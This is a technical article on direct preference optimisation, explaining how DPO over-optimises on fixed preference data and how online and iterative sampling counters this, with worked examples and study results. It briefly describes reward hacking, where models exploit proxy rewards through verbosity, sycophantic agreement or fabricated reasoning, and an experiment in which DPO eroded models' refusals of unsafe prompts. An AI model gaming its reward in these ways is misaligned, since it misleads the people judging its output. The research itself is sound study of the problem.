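# Online sampling and iterative DPO as a defence against reward over-optimisation

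## Preference training, proxy rewards and Goodhart's law

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on people's choices between pairs of answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the procedure OpenAI used for InstructGPT and GPT-4. DPO usually uses a dataset of pairs collected before training. On such a dataset, the model's answers often improve for a while and then get worse, a pattern called reward over-optimisation. One proposed remedy is online or iterative DPO, which draws new answers from the model during training, has a judge rank them, and trains the model on the ranked answers.

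### From demonstrations to a reward

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$, so it can be treated as a *policy*, written $\pi(y \mid x)$. After pre-training the model on large amounts of text, engineers usually move on to supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect prompts with good answers and train the model to make those answers more probable. The resulting model normally serves as the *reference policy*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a fixed baseline for measuring later drift.

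People often find it easier to choose the better of two answers than to write a good one. So in the next stage the fine-tuned model produces two answers to each prompt and a labeller picks one. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns such choices into numbers. It assumes that every response has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, the reward, and that only the difference between two scores matters:

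$$p(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. The model cannot represent circular preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

In the classical procedure engineers then fit a second network, the reward model, to the labels, and use reinforcement learning to find the policy that maximises

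$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they differ more, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on it. This penalty keeps the policy close to the reference because a reward model is reliable only on responses similar to those it was trained on.

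This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof is short. As Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, write it out, dividing the objective by $\beta$ and rearranging leaves $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the first is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$. In words, each response keeps its reference probability, multiplied by an exponential in its reward. With $\beta = 0.5$, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds against its rivals by about 7. With $\beta = 0.1$ the factor is about 22,000.

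### The DPO and IPO losses

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, which is a sum over every possible response. DPO gets round it. Take logarithms of the solution and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and the $Z$ term is the same in both, so it cancels. Now put the policy in training in place of $\pi^*$, write $y_w$ for the preferred and $y_l$ for the rejected response, and define the log-ratio gap

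$$h = \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

The policy under which the recorded choices are most probable is the one that minimises

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,[\log \sigma(\beta h)].$$

Offline DPO uses no separate reward model and does no sampling during training. The quantity $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ serves as an implicit reward. Each update raises the probability of the preferred response $y_w$ relative to the rejected response $y_l$, most strongly on pairs that the implicit reward currently ranks incorrectly. The loss has no separate KL term, so the KL penalty acts only through $\beta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and only on responses in the dataset.

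Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues found a weakness in this loss. If everyone prefers the first of two responses, Bradley–Terry can match that 100% preference only with an infinite reward gap, so the DPO optimum gives the second response probability zero, whatever the value of $\beta$. Real unanimity may be rare, but a pair with a single label always looks unanimous, even if one person in five would have chosen differently. The classical procedure may avoid this problem by accident, because its reward model tends to underfit such labels, which keeps the policy nearer to the reference.

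Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the logarithm with a squared error around a finite target:

$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right].$$

Once the gap reaches the margin $1/(2\beta)$, widening it further raises the loss. If the reference policy rates the two responses as equally likely, the winner in the unanimous example ends at 62% with $\beta = 1$ and at 99.3% with $\beta = 0.1$. With DPO, it moves towards 100% in both cases. Authors scale this margin differently, so values of $\beta$ from different papers are not directly comparable.

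### Proxy, gold and the curve that turns down

Goodhart's law states that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In preference training, the measure is a *proxy* for what people want, either a reward model or a finite set of labels. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists verbosity, sycophantic agreement and fabricated reasoning among the behaviours that make the proxy reward diverge from the true reward.

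To measure the damage one needs a second signal that counts as the truth, the *gold* preference. Human labels are too expensive in the quantities required. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the human. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. On 90,000 of these pairs the researchers trained proxies of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked both scores. The gold score rose and later fell while the proxy score went on rising. For reinforcement learning the gold curve fitted

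$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})},$$

where $R$ is the gain over the starting policy and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, with height $b\,d$. Take $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, numbers chosen only to make the arithmetic easy:

| Distance d | KL divergence | Gold gain R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
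| 2 | 4 | 1.31 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 1.36 (peak) |
| 4 | 16 | 1.23 |
| 6 | 36 | 0.62 |
| 7.39 | 54.6 | 0 |
| 8 | 64 | −0.32 |

Past a KL divergence of about 55, this policy is worse than the one it started from. The peak is sensitive to $b$. Setting $b$ to 0.4 moves the peak out to a KL divergence of about 20 and a gain of 1.79. In the experiments, larger proxies had a smaller $b$, while $a$ hardly changed. The formula is an empirical fit, and it cannot be right very close to the origin, where it implies an infinite slope.

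Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty and found that it acted like early stopping. It halted the policy sooner along the same curve but didn't increase the gold reward at a given KL divergence, though they suspected that this result depends on the training settings. They also warned against using KL divergence to compare different optimisation methods, because reinforcement learning needs far more of it than picking the best of $n$ samples does for the same gain.

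Their experiments showed that more preference data helps, but gave no rule for how much. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives one, in which the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL budget, which limits the policy's drift. With a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation. A sensible budget grows with the logarithm of the data, so doubling the budget means squaring the number of comparisons. Part of the proof rests on the point that the optimiser can only treat a response absent from every comparison as average. The theory also treats the rewards of different responses as independent, which is too pessimistic because a real reward model generalises from one answer to similar ones.

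### One riddle and four terms

Gao and colleagues print what happened to a single prompt: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The policy's first attempt was a ramble about mussels and clams. The proxy's favourite among ten samples was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Its favourite among a hundred was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. (Single prompts are noisy, and the smooth curve appears only on averaging over many.)

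*Offline* training on this riddle uses comparisons collected before training starts, say between the sponge and a leaking pipe, and keeps using them however much the policy changes. In *online* training, a model answers the riddle again during training and a judge ranks the new answers. The judge may be a person, a reward model, another language model with a suitable prompt, or an exact checker. *On-policy* means that the answers come from the current policy rather than an earlier checkpoint or another model. Data can be online without being on-policy, for instance when a different model writes the new answers. An offline dataset written by the reference policy is on-policy at the first training step and becomes less so with each step after. Most methods called "online" gather their answers in batches between updates, which makes them only partly online, as Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026)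 point out in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*.

*Coverage* is how well the distribution that produced the data, $\mu$, represents a policy's responses. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) defines it using the largest value of the ratio $\pi(y \mid x)/\mu(y \mid x)$. If $\mu$ yields the tornado answer once in 10,000 tries and the trained policy gives it once in five, the ratio is 2,000 and coverage is poor. If $\mu$ never yields it, the ratio is infinite. Coverage depends on the policy, so a dataset that covers the reference policy well can still cover the trained policy badly.

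### Extrapolation error and judge error

Suppose the riddle has three possible answers (sponge, pipe, tornado), all equally likely under the reference policy, and the dataset compares only the first two. Suppose the IPO margin requires the sponge to be twice as likely as the pipe. Probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25% satisfy this, but so do 2%, 1% and 97%, with exactly the same loss. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give this kind of example for their own method, and prove that the solution becomes unique once the data include every response that the reference policy can produce. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), who measured over-optimisation in offline DPO, construct a similar case for the DPO loss in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. In a real network, probability does not shift this freely, because training starts from the reference policy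 and similar answers share parameters. But neither loss penalises a rise in the tornado's probability. This is an example of *extrapolation error*, which is error on responses about which the training data contain no information.

Sampling from the policy addresses it directly. If 97% of a policy's responses are about tornadoes, sampling will produce one almost at once, and a competent judge will mark it down. But if the judge is the small proxy from the riddle, the tornado scores 0.90 against the sponge's 0.23, and training on the new pair makes tornado responses more likely. *Judge error* is the error that remains after a response has been sampled and labelled, because the label is wrong. The two problems can share a cause. The proxy may have overrated the tornado because its own training data contained nothing like it, but the policy is still trained on a bad label. A low $\beta$ then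 makes judge error more harmful. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, show that the gap between training on the gold reward and training on a proxy grows exponentially with the size of the proxy's error and with $1/\beta$.

Error in the proxy reward does not necessarily make the gold reward fall under further optimisation. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise of the same variance, each further point of proxy reward still adds half a point of gold reward on average. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the downturn mostly to responses outside the proxy's training distribution. Under simplifying assumptions (constant coefficients, distances that add up), they calculate that covering the same distance $d$ in $k$ rounds, with a reward model retrained on fresh labels each time, adds $b\,d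 \log k$ to the gold score. In the example above, four rounds of distance 1 would give a gain of 4, against 1.23 for a single run to distance 4. The assumptions are generous, and the calculated improvement does not recover any loss from noise already included in $a$.

Their set-up cannot detect systematic judge error, because the gold model is right by definition. The gold model gave 0.55 to an answer that called a pothole "a structural vulnerability", more than it gave the sponge answer. A policy trained on perfect copies of those labels would learn to prefer the pothole answer.

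Online training differs from offline training in its data, and often in its loss and its judge as well. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, separate these by holding the loss fixed and changing only the source of the responses. This tests whether the gap between offline and online training comes from the responses used or from the loss applied to them. They also train the online judge on the same human comparisons that the offline policy learns from, so any advantage for online training can't come from extra human information.

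## How DPO degrades on a fixed dataset

Offline DPO can over-optimise even though it trains no separate reward model, because the policy also acts as one. Its implicit reward assigns a value to every possible response, including the vast majority that labellers never compared. In classical RLHF, an error in the reward model does harm once reinforcement learning finds a response that exploits it. DPO can do the same harm without this search, because when the implicit reward for a response is too high, the policy already gives that response too high a probability.

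### Sixty-three training runs

Rafailov and colleagues measured the consequences on a summarisation task. Their dataset, TL;DR, contains Reddit posts with about 92,000 pairs of summaries, one preferred and one rejected. They took Pythia, a family of open models, at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, fine-tuned each size on the task, and then ran preference training for one pass through the pairs. They compared DPO and IPO with a third loss, SLiC, which is $\max(0,\, 1 - \beta h)$. This loss falls linearly to zero at $\beta h = 1$ and stays there, so a pair with a wide enough gap stops affecting the policy. They tested seven values of $\beta$ for each loss and model size, for a total of 63 runs.

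GPT-4 Turbo, the gold judge, compared each model's summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset, in random order to cancel its known bias towards one position. With 256 posts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the pattern across runs is stronger evidence than any single checkpoint.

For all three losses, win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. In runs with a low $\beta$, which lets the model drift far from the reference model, win rates mostly peaked after about a quarter of the epoch, then fell while the KL divergence kept rising. This decline can't be overfitting from repeated examples, because training had not yet repeated any pair. The curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also described these runs, with half the error of a parabola in the KL divergence. But a parabola in the square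 root of the KL divergence fit about as well, so the result is only weak evidence for Gao and colleagues' formula.

IPO drifted less than the other two losses at the same $\beta$ and degraded less, as its finite margin would suggest. Model size also affected degradation. The 1-billion-parameter model began to deteriorate almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no over-optimisation. A smaller check with DPO and SLiC, using Gemma 2 2B and Anthropic's dialogue preferences, showed similar trends.

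The usual training statistics did not reveal the degradation. For DPO and SLiC, implicit-reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred response has the higher implicit reward, had almost no correlation with the win rate. IPO showed a weak correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it vanished within any one model size. The training loss was no more informative. This is probably because accuracy measures how well the policy ranks summaries in the dataset, whereas the win rate depends on the summaries it writes, and a policy can rank summaries correctly but still write bad ones.

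Part of the exploitation involves length, since DPO amplifies any bias towards long answers in its data. Rafailov and colleagues found that the length of a model's own responses predicted their implicit reward best for small models and for runs with a tight KL budget. They suggest that a model with limited capacity or a tight KL budget falls back on simple features. Adding a length penalty to the loss changed the trade-off between drift and win rate but did not remove the hump in win rate. Length is unlikely to be the main cause of the degradation, because the runs with wide KL budgets degraded most even though their rewards depended less on length.

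### The same curve in newer models

Pythia is a weak model by current standards, and GPT-4 is an imperfect gold judge. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the summarisation experiment with Llama-3.2-3B and a gold reward model. At $\beta = 0.01$, DPO's win rate peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined. Most of the modified losses in the comparison did the same. A mismatch between labels and judge cannot explain the decline, because the same reward model labelled the training pairs and scored the results.

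Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B). The preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers by many models, including GPT-4. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, the win rate against the starting model rose for the first few epochs and then dropped significantly for all three. The peak came much later than the one on Pythia, but the two studies differ in too many settings to say why. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was not the best one, which fits the earlier finding that the loss tracks quality badly.

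Offline DPO can still be worthwhile. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes preference data in which Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred answers and the far weaker Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones, so none came from the model being trained. DPO on these pairs raised the average benchmark score of a 7-billion-parameter development model from 70.3 to 72.9, while further supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone lowered it to 64.5. The engineers also found that more pairs did not always help, so they tuned the dataset size like any other setting and stressed early stopping. They chose checkpoints by benchmark scores and by trying out the models on sample questions, which takes more work than watching the loss.

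### More responses than comparisons

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{235}$ different texts of 50 tokens, but the dataset typically compares only a handful for each Reddit post. The loss depends only on the difference in $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ between the two responses in each comparison. With 92,000 comparisons there are at most 92,000 such differences, so the log ratios across all prompts and responses can change in an enormous number of ways without changing the loss. Probabilities must still sum to one, but unseen responses can gain whatever probability the others lose.

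Rafailov and colleagues illustrate this with a single prompt that has three possible responses. Two labellers disagree about the first two, so the data are {$y_1$ beats $y_2$, $y_2$ beats $y_1$}, and $y_3$ appears nowhere. If the reference policy rates $y_1$ and $y_2$ as equally likely, the average DPO loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(\beta h) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-\beta h),$$

where $h$ is now simply $\log(\pi(y_1)/\pi(y_2))$. The loss is smallest at $h = 0$, where it equals $\log 2$, or about 0.693. Any policy that makes $y_1$ and $y_2$ equally likely achieves this. The probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) do so, and so do (0.01, 0.01, 0.98) and, as the limiting case, (0, 0, 1). With $\beta = 1$, the policy (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) has a loss of 0.752, which is worse than that of a policy that almost always gives the response nobody has judged.

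The disagreement between labellers keeps the minimum finite, but the problem also occurs when labellers agree. In the riddle, the tornado's probability was just as free when they consistently preferred the sponge to the pipe. For such consistent pairs, *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) points out that the DPO loss can approach its minimum by lowering the rejected response's probability, whatever happens to the preferred one's. Lowering the rejected response's probability also widens $h$ faster. If the preferred response starts at a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one at 0.1, taking one percentage point from the rejected response widens $h$ by 0.105, while adding one to the preferred response widens it by only 0.025.

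*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that full coverage removes the ambiguity for DPO, as it does for IPO. In the three-response example, if labellers also split evenly between $y_1$ and $y_3$ and the reference policy is uniform, the only solution gives each response a probability of one third.

Rafailov and colleagues tested whether training reaches the bad solutions that the loss permits, using a toy problem small enough to track every possible output. A policy starts at the root of a tree and chooses one of three branches at each of three steps, much as a language model chooses tokens, which gives 27 possible sequences. They fine-tuned a small recurrent network on three of these sequences, then applied DPO, IPO or SLiC to one preference between two of the three. With all three losses, a substantial share of the probability moved to sequences absent from the data and concentrated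 on a few of them. The same trend appeared at $\beta$ values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. Repeated DPO runs differed considerably, as expected if many solutions are equally good. Because one preference is an extreme case of scarce data, the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the drift than for its size in a real model.

The parameter $\beta$ ought to prevent such drift, since it stands for a KL penalty. Nguyen and colleagues explain why it loses its grip. For small $h$, the DPO loss is approximately

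$$\log 2 \;-\; \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[h] \;+\; \frac{\beta^2}{8}\,\mathbb{E}[h^2].$$

The middle term pushes the gaps wider, and the last term is the penalty. If the pairs come from the current policy, the gradient of $\mathbb{E}[h^2]$ is proportional to the gradient of the KL divergence. If they come from the reference policy, this holds only while the current policy is close to the reference. For example, if training cuts the probability of both responses in a pair to a tenth, $h$ and the penalty stay the same, although the policy has moved a long way. In a toy problem with four responses, the two gradients pointed in nearly the same direction at high $\beta$, but at low $\beta$ their agreement fell quickly and could turn negative.

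Rafailov and colleagues add another explanation, which works token by token. One can read a DPO policy as estimating, at each point in a sentence, the value of continuing from there:

$$V = \beta \log \sum_{t} \pi_{\text{ref}}(t)\, \exp\!\big(u(t)/\beta\big),$$

where $u(t)$ is the estimated worth of choosing token $t$ next. The sum includes tokens that never follow this text in the data. Imagine 100 equally likely next tokens, of which 99 are worth 0, while the model wrongly values one unseen token at 1. With $\beta = 1$ the estimate $V$ is 0.02, so the mistake hardly matters. With $\beta = 0.1$ it is 0.54, and with $\beta = 0.01$ it is 0.95, almost as if the mistaken token were the only option. This would explain why a policy can fit its data well and still write badly at low $\beta$, but it remains a theoretical argument without an experiment of its own.

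### Why preferred responses become less likely

Offline DPO lowers the probability of the rejected responses, as intended, but it often lowers the probability of the preferred responses too. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the average probability of preferred responses also falls on test data. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tracked individual responses over four epochs. Of the preferred responses that became less probable in the first epoch, 99.63% continued to do so in each of the next three.

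Some of the fall in the preferred responses' likelihood is unavoidable. Engineers usually fine-tune the reference policy on these responses first, so they resemble its samples, and any shift away from the reference policy lowers the average log-probability of that policy's samples. If a reference policy divides its probability equally between two good answers and training shifts the split to 90% and 10%, the average log-probability of the two falls by 0.51, although the policy still gives good answers. Falling likelihood on its own is therefore not a reliable sign that the policy is getting worse. Rafailov and colleagues found that win rates first rose as the preferred responses became less likely, and dropped only beyond a certain point.

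Cho and colleagues tracked the combined probability of the preferred and rejected responses while training Qwen2.5-0.5B, and found that it declined steadily. They conclude that probability was moving to responses outside the data, and attribute this to both the form of the loss and the lack of fresh samples. However, they trained for 100 epochs on 1% of a dataset, which is unusual. Their measurement also covers only two exact texts, so it can't show whether the probability moved to nonsense or to good paraphrases.

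Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, trained models on one prompt at a time, with single-token answers, to show where probability goes when the preferred response loses it. They call this loss likelihood displacement. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but the gains went to harmless variants such as "yes". When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and the probability of the opposite answer, "Yes", rose.

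Displacement arises because responses share parameters. If each response had its own independent score, a DPO step on one pair would always make the preferred response more likely. Suppose a model places words on a line from negative to positive, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. To favour "No" over "Never", training moves the model's internal state by the difference between them, −1 − (−2) = +1. This lowers the score of "Never" by two units and that of "No" by one, so the gap between them widens as the loss requires, but it also raises the score of "Yes". Real models use thousands of dimensions, but Razin and colleagues prove that the same subtraction determines which tokens become more likely. When the two responses are more alike, more of their shared content cancels out in the subtraction.

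For longer answers, they compute a similarity score from the model's internal representations of the two responses. When they trained on groups of 512 pairs, preferred responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores, in exactly the predicted order, and gained probability in the groups with the lowest scores. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a milder effect for single pairs. One update made the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and hardly affected unrelated text. Responses similar in meaning to the preferred one also became more likely, and the paper suggests that such spillovers may cause displacement when a dataset contains many pairs.

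Off-policy data can worsen the degradation through what *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls a squeezing effect. Once two responses have diverged, training pushes down the rejected response's next word without pushing up any particular word in the same position. A gradient step raises the score of every other word in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely of them gains the most from the lost probability. The table shows one step of size 1 on four possible words.

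| Next word | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80% | 60% |
| B | 20% | 14% | 28% |
| C | 9% | 6% | 11% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1% |

Lowering the probability of the unlikely word D also lowers the probabilities of B and C, and only A's rises. Lowering the probability of A, a word the policy would probably have chosen itself, raises all the others. Rejected answers written by another model contain many words like D. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) proves a related result, that DPO can shift probability to responses that were already likely before training, even though nobody preferred them. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes squeezing to the same downward updates, whose effects grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply.

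DPO on a fixed dataset can degrade a model even when the model wrote the answers. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer each of a set of unsafe prompts twice, and labelled refusals as preferable to compliance. In more than 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals, so a reward model chose between two very similar texts. Although the only goal was to make the model refuse, DPO training on these pairs cut its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Gemma-2B-IT's rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers prevented the drop. Razin and colleagues think displacement is often benign in general instruction training, where DPO has a good record. In the refusal experiment, the pairs were on-policy when training began, but nobody sampled or labelled new answers as the models started to comply.

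## Online and iterative DPO, step by step

Online and iterative DPO use the same loss as offline DPO but draw new training pairs from the policy as it changes. In the refusal experiment, a judge would therefore have seen the models' first compliant answers and could have marked them down before they became common.

### The training loop

The procedure needs prompts but no stored preferences:

```text
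policy    = supervised fine-tuned model
reference = copy of policy

repeat until the training budget runs out:
    sampler = copy of policy                     (the refresh)
    draw s batches of prompts
    for each prompt x:
        sample n responses to x from sampler
        ask the judge to score or compare them
        keep one preferred and one rejected response
        (skip x if all n responses tie)
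    for each of the s batches:
        compute h for every pair, using policy and reference
        take one gradient step on -log sigmoid(beta * h)

return the checkpoint that scores best on held-out prompts
```

Versions differ mainly in $n$, the number of responses per prompt, and $s$, the number of updates between refreshes. With $s = 1$, every batch comes from the current policy, and training is fully online. In iterative DPO, $s$ is several hundred or more, and each pass through the outer loop is called a round. With no refreshes, the procedure is offline DPO on responses from the starting model. The IPO or SLiC loss can replace the DPO loss without any other change.

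The policy's parameters affect the loss both through $h$ and through which responses the judge sees. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) takes the gradient through $h$ only and treats the sampled responses and their labels as fixed data. Each update is then an ordinary DPO update on very recent data, which makes the method easy to add to existing code. But the loss function changes at every refresh, so its values at different times are not comparable.

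### Sampling in the three-response example

In the earlier example, the offline data left the probability of $y_3$ undetermined. Suppose that $y_3$ is a bad answer and that the policy has drifted to the probabilities (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) during offline training. If we sample two responses from this policy and show them to a judge, both are $y_3$ in 64% of cases. The two log ratios are then identical, so $h$ is zero whatever the policy is, and the pair has no effect on training.

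In $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 32\%$ of cases, however, $y_3$ is paired with $y_1$ or $y_2$ and loses. If $\beta = 1$ and the reference policy rates all three responses equally, $h = \log(0.1/0.8) \approx -2.1$ for such a pair. The gradient then has 89% of its maximum size, compared with 50% for a pair with $h = 0$. The probability of $y_3$ falls quickly, so the sampler draws it less often. Once it is down to 1%, only 2% of pairs include both $y_3$ and another response, so the judge mostly compares responses that the policy often gives.

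The example also shows when sampling comes too late. The table gives the chance that $n$ samples include both $y_3$ and at least one different response.

| Policy | n = 2 | n = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 44% | 96% |
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) | 32% | 83% |
| (0.01, 0.01, 0.98) | 4% | 15% |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0% | 0% |

When the policy is at (0, 0, 1), every pair compares $y_3$ with itself, so the policy learns nothing however many samples it draws. Sampling therefore has to start before the policy collapses. Drawing more samples per prompt helps if the policy is close to collapse but has not yet reached it.

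Long answers are rarely identical word for word, but they can all share the same fault. This is easy to see in mathematics, where an exact checker marks each answer right or wrong. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) skipped every problem whose sampled answers were all correct or all incorrect, which removed roughly half of each batch. They also found that the policy's next-token choices became much less varied during online training on mathematics, and that rewarding variety directly did not reliably prevent this.

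### Two random samples, or the best and worst of several

The simplest way to form a pair is to draw two responses and let the judge pick the better one. Many such pairs are nearly ties, so their labels are mostly noise. The usual alternative is to draw more responses, score them with a reward model, and keep the best and the worst. If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected gap between the best and worst scores is 1.1 standard deviations for two samples, 2.1 for four and 2.8 for eight.

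Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous RLHF*, compared two samples with four and found that the gap roughly doubled, as this calculation predicts. Training progressed so much faster with four that they halved both the learning rate and the number of steps. The policies reached the same gold win rate in just over half the time, but at a higher KL divergence. This extra drift was smaller in larger models but still visible at 2.8 billion parameters. It may arise because choosing the highest of several proxy scores also selects for answers that the proxy overrates, such as the tornado answer.

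The chosen answers are still fairly typical of the policy. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites a bound of $\log n - (n-1)/n$ on the KL divergence between the best of $n$ samples and the policy they came from. For $n = 8$ this is 1.2. Most groups also sample at a temperature below 1, which favours the more probable tokens, so their samples are not exactly on-policy. Guo and colleagues sampled at 0.9, while Dong and colleagues drew half of their responses at 1.0 and half at 0.7 to get more variety.

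An exact checker marks answers only as right or wrong and can't identify the best or worst, so Lanchantin and colleagues paired a random correct answer with a random incorrect one. Averaging the loss over every possible correct–incorrect pair for a problem made no substantial difference.

### Three early experiments

Collecting new comparisons during training is older than DPO. Anthropic and Meta had both done it with reinforcement learning, for Claude and Llama 2. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) applied it to DPO and compared an offline run with an iterative run that used the same number of labels.

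Xiong and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's dialogue prompts, with a 13-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. The offline run used 77,000 labelled pairs. The iterative run started with 25,000 of these and used the remaining 52,000 labels on new pairs, over three rounds in total. On held-out prompts, the gold reward rose from 0.27 to 2.15 with offline DPO and to 2.67 with iterative DPO. The gap was wider on prompts from a different dataset, where offline DPO scored 1.71 and iterative DPO scored 2.46. GPT-4 compared the two models on 100 of the held-out prompts and preferred the iterative model on 42 and the offline model on 13, with 45 ties. The offline baseline was strong because Xiong and colleagues used the gold model to pick its best checkpoint.

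In each new pair, one response came from the latest policy and the other from the starting model, which protects against collapse. In the three-response example at (0.01, 0.01, 0.98), with a uniform starting model, 66% of pairs would compare $y_3$ with a different response, instead of 4%.

The judge in the iterative run was the gold model itself, so the run had no judge error. Xiong and colleagues also tested a method that used no new gold labels, multi-step RSO (rejection sampling optimisation). It fits a reward model to the offline pairs and uses that model to select and label new responses. The aim is to train on samples from the ideal policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}} \exp(r/\beta)$. Rejection sampling produces these by drawing from the reference policy and keeping each response with probability $\exp((r - r_{\max})/\beta)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. If a typical response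 scores one point below the maximum and $\beta = 0.1$, this keeps about one response in 22,000. Multi-step RSO instead lowers $\beta$ in stages, and the policy from each stage supplies the candidates for the next. With eleven stages, each would keep about 40%.

Multi-step RSO reached a gold reward of 2.59, achieving 85% of iterative DPO's improvement over offline DPO. So most of the benefit did not require new information about the gold model's preferences. It may have come from training on more relevant responses, or from the separate reward model, which Xiong and colleagues suspect generalises better than a policy does, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

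Guo and colleagues refreshed the sampler at every update and used no reward model. Their policy was PaLM 2-XS, the smallest version of a Google language model, and the judge was the large version, PaLM 2-L, with a prompt that listed the qualities of a good answer. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged the results to cancel its position bias. On Reddit summaries, the win rate of offline DPO against the starting model dropped sharply around step 3,500. Online DPO overtook it after about 4,000 steps and kept improving. People then compared the best checkpoint of each:

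| Task and loss | Online wins | Ties | Offline wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, DPO | 64% | 29% | 8% |
| Summaries, IPO | 65% | 31% | 4% |
| Summaries, SLiC | 71% | 27% | 2% |
| Helpful dialogue, DPO | 59% | 21% | 20% |
| Harmless dialogue, DPO | 60% | 36% | 4% |

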